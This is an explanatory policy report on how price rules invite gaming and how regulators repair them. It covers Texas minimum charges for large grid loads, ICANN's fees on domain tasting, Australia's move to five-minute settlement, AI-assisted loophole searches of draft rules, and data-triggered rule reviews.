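### Whether a minimum charge punishes useful flexibility

A customer that pays the same whatever it does has one less reason to be flexible. The American Conservation Coalition (ACC 2025), a conservative environmental group, raised a related objection when discussing federal rules for large loads: connection studies often assume a new customer will draw its full demand at all times. The group wants the customer's share of the cost to reflect that customer's real effect on the grid, including any promise to cut back and any on-site storage or generation.

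Texas staff replied to the simplest version of this argument. According to K&L Gates's summary, even a customer that can stop completely at the peaks is likely to need large network upgrades, because it draws so much power at one place the rest of the time. The high price of scarce power also still gives flexible customers a reason to cut their use. The mine will stop once power costs $40 more than usual, whatever it pays for transmission.

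Neither reply fully deals with a data centre that signs a binding promise to switch off. An engineer can't build a smaller line just because a customer has usually switched off in the past, but might if the utility had the right to disconnect that customer. The utility could then charge the full minimum only on the firm part of the customer's demand, and less on the part it may interrupt.

The commission also asks about two options that would leave some reward in place. The first is a weighted average of contracted demand and demand at the twelve peaks. With 80% of the weight on contracted demand, the mine can avoid at most $1.52 million. Shutting down ten times a month costs it $1.44 million, so it would have little reason to do so. The second is a "ratchet", which sets the minimum at a percentage of contracted demand. At 80%, the mine gains nothing by cutting below 80 MW, but it still gets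 the full reward for cutting the 20 MW above that level. It would switch off only those 20 MW of machines, losing $288,000 of production to save the same $1.52 million.

The ratchet therefore gives a strong price incentive for a limited amount of flexibility, while the average gives a weak incentive for all of it. With the average, the right weight depends on what a lower peak is worth. If cutting peak demand by one kilowatt saves $15 a year in the cost of future lines, customers should be able to avoid about a fifth of the $76 rate. Nobody in Texas has established the actual saving, so any weight is still a guess.

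### Putting a price on free actions

One of the clearest repairs of a price rule comes from the sale of internet domain names. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates these names, used to let registrars, the companies that sell them, cancel a new registration within five days for a full refund. This grace period was useful when a customer mistyped a name or a card payment failed.

Some registrars wrote software that registered names in bulk, put advertisements on them and counted the visitors. Before the five days were up, the software kept the few names that would earn more than the yearly fee of about $6 and cancelled the rest. This practice became known as domain tasting. In January 2007, ten registrars made about 45 million of the 48 million cancellations in .com and .net.

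ICANN repaired the rule in two stages. From July 2008, it charged registrars 20 cents for each cancellation above a monthly allowance of 50 names or 10% of the registrar's net new registrations, whichever was greater. From April 2009, registrars also lost the registration fee on cancellations above the allowance. The monthly totals come from ICANN's status report of August 2009.

| Month | Price of an excess cancellation | Cancellations |
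|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Nothing | More than 17 million |
| July 2008 | 20 cents | About 2.8 million |
| April 2009 | The full fee, nearly $7 for .com | Fewer than 60,000 |

Google had said in January 2008 that it would stop paying for advertisements on such new names, which must have made tasting less attractive. But there were still 17 million cancellations in June, and the sudden drop in July is hard to explain without the fee.

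Twenty cents was enough because tasters failed so often. If a fraction *k* of attempts succeeds and each failure costs *f*, the fee adds

*f* × (1 − *k*) / *k*

to the cost of each success. A taster that keeps one name in a hundred pays nearly $20 extra for it. A shop that keeps 99 in a hundred pays a fifth of a cent, or nothing within the allowance.

The same formula works for refund claims that an agent can rewrite and resubmit for free. A 50-cent fee, returned when a claim succeeds, adds $4.50 to the cost of each success for an agent that wins one time in ten, and about 6 cents for a customer who wins nine times in ten. But honest people with uncertain claims would pay more too. Fifty cents is trivial for someone disputing an airline charge, whereas a fee on benefit appeals would fall on people with little money and a difficult case. Allowing each person some free attempts helps, as long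 as no one can collect them under many names.

In Texas, the free action is asking to join the grid. Requests had reached 474,000 MW by August 2026, more than five times the grid's record demand, and Masum notes that many of the projects may never connect. One plan was to take a deposit before the grid operator finished its study. A company that withdrew would lose the part of its deposit that the utility had already spent on it, plus four-fifths of the rest. This should discourage companies from requesting connections in several places for the same data centre, but it also favours firms that can afford to tie up the money.

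### Matching the interval to what the rule pays for

Australia's main electricity market decided every five minutes which power stations would run, but until 2021 it paid them the average price over half an hour. If the price hit A$14,000 per megawatt-hour in the first five minutes and then fell to the market's floor of −A$1,000 for the other twenty-five, the average was A$1,500.

| Payment per megawatt-hour | Half-hour average | Five-minute price |
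|---|---|---|
| Battery that supplies power during the shortage | A$1,500 | A$14,000 |
| Power station that joins in afterwards | A$1,500 | −A$1,000 |

Under the old rule, a generator that saw an early spike could offer its power at the floor price, be sure of running and still collect A$1,500. The battery that had helped when power was short earned no more than the generator that joined late. Sun Metals, a zinc refinery in Queensland, asked for the rule to be changed in 2015. The rule-making commission agreed in November 2017, and five-minute payments began on 1 October 2021.

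The table shows how incentives changed, which is more reliable evidence than any comparison of average prices. Wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2022 were more than triple those of a year earlier, mostly because of expensive fuel and coal plant breakdowns, and that increase would hide almost any effect of the new rule.

The repair came nearly six years after the request, and companies had to replace or reprogram meters and rebuild their billing systems. Five minutes is still a long time for a battery that can reverse in under a second. Elia's warning about fast batteries in Belgium describes much the same weakness that the old Australian average had.

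Australia shortened its interval and Texas plans to lengthen one, but both changes can be right. The Australian market pays for energy whose value changes every five minutes, so averaging over a longer interval pays people for actions taken at the wrong time. A Texan power line serves its customers all year, so a few minutes of use are a poor measure of who needs it.

### Searching a draft with AI agents

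The pre-adoption test covers only the actions its designer thought to include. If the model of the mine included only "run" and "shut down", the test would not show that the owner could split the site in two. Language models can suggest moves like this because they can process the text of the draft rule and were trained on accounts of how people got round other rules.

In 2022, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed a program called Shelter Check, which lawmakers would run on a draft tax law to find avoidance schemes before passing it. The most direct evidence that this kind of search can work is Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which an untrained model found 54% of the known loopholes in real regulations just by writing many plans. That is a large share for such a simple method, but it missed nearly half, so a rule may still have loopholes even if a search finds none.

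Two separate searches give a rough idea of how much remains. Suppose one model finds 30 loopholes, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The two lists contain 36 different loopholes. The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake gives a total of about 40, so about four are missing. But language models tend to find the same loopholes, which makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate too low. It would be safer to treat 40 as a minimum and to have people who earn their living from the rule do one of the two searches.

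An official then has to check each suspected loophole, because a model that writes thousands of plans will produce many that are illegal, impractical or harmless. The official can do part of this by adding the suspected move to the list of actions in the pre-adoption test, solving again and measuring how much money shifts. Splitting the mine would rank near the top, at up to $6.18 million a year for every 100 MW. The rule-maker has to repeat the search after each amendment, in case it has left another version of the strategy open.

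Publishing the results is risky because it shows companies which loopholes are still open and how to use them. But regulators usually publish their drafts for comment, and any company with a few hundred dollars can run the same search on a draft, with no duty to report what it finds. If the regulator searches first, it at least knows as much about the loopholes as the companies do.

### Reviews triggered by data

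No test will catch every problem, so a price rule also needs a clause that says when it must be reviewed. Most reviews happen on a fixed schedule, and automated responses to a rule can grow a lot between them. Citi's price-protection refunds rose about 23-fold between 2015 and 2017. If the growth was steady, refunds doubled roughly every five months, so a clause requiring a review at the first doubling would have triggered one in about five months. An annual review could have taken up to a year.

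The two runs of the pre-adoption test suggest where to set the trigger. A utility that had budgeted for the 5% manual response in the Canadian trial could promise a review once the average response reached 10%, which would happen when about a quarter of homes had automated. The utility would still have time to change the reward before spending most of the money.

The trigger needs data that somebody is already collecting. The July proposal in Texas would help, because each year utilities would report how much they collect from each class of customer and update each class's share of the cost. A shift in costs between large customers and households would then show up within about a year.

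A price rule that may change at any time is worth less to the people who respond to it. Someone who buys a battery with a ten-year payback, for example, will want a higher reward if the tariff might not last. Promising existing customers their old terms removes that uncertainty but also preserves the rule's flaw, as California's 20-year promise to solar owners does. A shorter guarantee, long enough to recover most of the battery's cost, would be a fair compromise for a household, though a firm whose only investment is a software update hardly needs one.
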